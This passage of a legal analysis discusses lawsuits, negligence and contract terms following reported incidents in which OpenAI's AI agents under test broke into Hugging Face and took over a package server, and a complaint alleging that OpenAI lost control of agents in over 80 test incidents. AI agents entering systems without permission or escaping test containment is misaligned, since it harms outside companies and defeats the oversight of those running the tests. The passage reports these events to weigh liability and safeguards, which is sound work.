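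Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on this basis in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also relies on a California law in force since January, which bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

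The new law rules out one excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It also has to show that it was itself injured. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident instead of doing other work. Hugging Face would have a far stronger claim to injury, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company made requests of OpenAI instead of suing.

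Courts have only begun to apply computer-access law to AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts after Amazon had told it to stop. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that a trial court initially sided with Amazon, but that an appeal court found on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a claim. The case offers limited guidance here because the customers had given the browser their passwords, while nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face.

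California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on grounds that depend less on intent. The lawsuit accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the community shares. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27.

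The fines requested are small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and the foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. The state also asks for orders to change how the company works and for any profits from the alleged violations, and these requests are probably the greater threat to OpenAI. OpenAI replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it is a weak defence, because a problem shared by every lab would have been easier for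 OpenAI to foresee.

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused a loss. The victim does not have to prove intent.

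The case against OpenAI looks fairly strong for the 7 July restart, when its staff already knew that agents had taken over the old package server. The loss is also easy to show, because Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's own mistakes, such as the misconfigured connector, contributed to the loss, and a court might reduce the damages for that.

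Not knowing about the open connection may not protect Anthropic and Irregular from a negligence claim, because people can be negligent about things a reasonable check would have revealed, and testing the connection would have taken very little effort. These victims would have more trouble proving a loss. It is difficult to put a price on several hundred rows of data that a model read, and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm.

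*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* proposes a simpler rule: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." This is stricter than negligence, under which a developer may switch off classifiers for a good reason if it takes enough care in other ways, though the rule is attractive as a moral judgement. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each such decision, including the risks considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. The record can be used to show that the company took care, but also that someone knew of a danger and carried on. A careful company should probably accept that risk.

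### Contracts between developers, evaluators and platforms

A contract can settle in advance who pays when a test goes wrong. A developer could require its evaluator to cover claims caused by a faulty test environment, and the evaluator could ask the developer to cover claims caused by a model that ignores its instructions. Without such terms, Anthropic and Irregular could spend years arguing over whether the connection or the model caused the damage.

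These terms bind only the companies that agree to them. The business whose name matched Irregular's fictional company had no contract with anyone involved, so it would have to rely on negligence or a similar claim. Hugging Face's position may be a little better, because OpenAI was its customer, and a platform's terms of service usually forbid customers from breaking in. JFrog is probably well protected, since software licences commonly limit what a supplier owes for flaws in its product.

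Notice of an incident may be worth more to the affected company than compensation. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the party that causes such an incident may also hold the main evidence, and may not look at it until something else prompts a review. The firm sensibly suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluators and sandbox platforms require notice of any incident that starts in a supplier's environment and reaches their own. It overstates its case when it says that the victims in both companies' incidents failed to notice the activity, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before it knew who was behind it.

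A useful clause in an evaluator's contract would also cover customers the incident did not affect, since several developers may be using the same scenario or model. It could require the evaluator to warn all its customers within a day, preserve the transcripts, and suspend the test until somebody has checked its connections.
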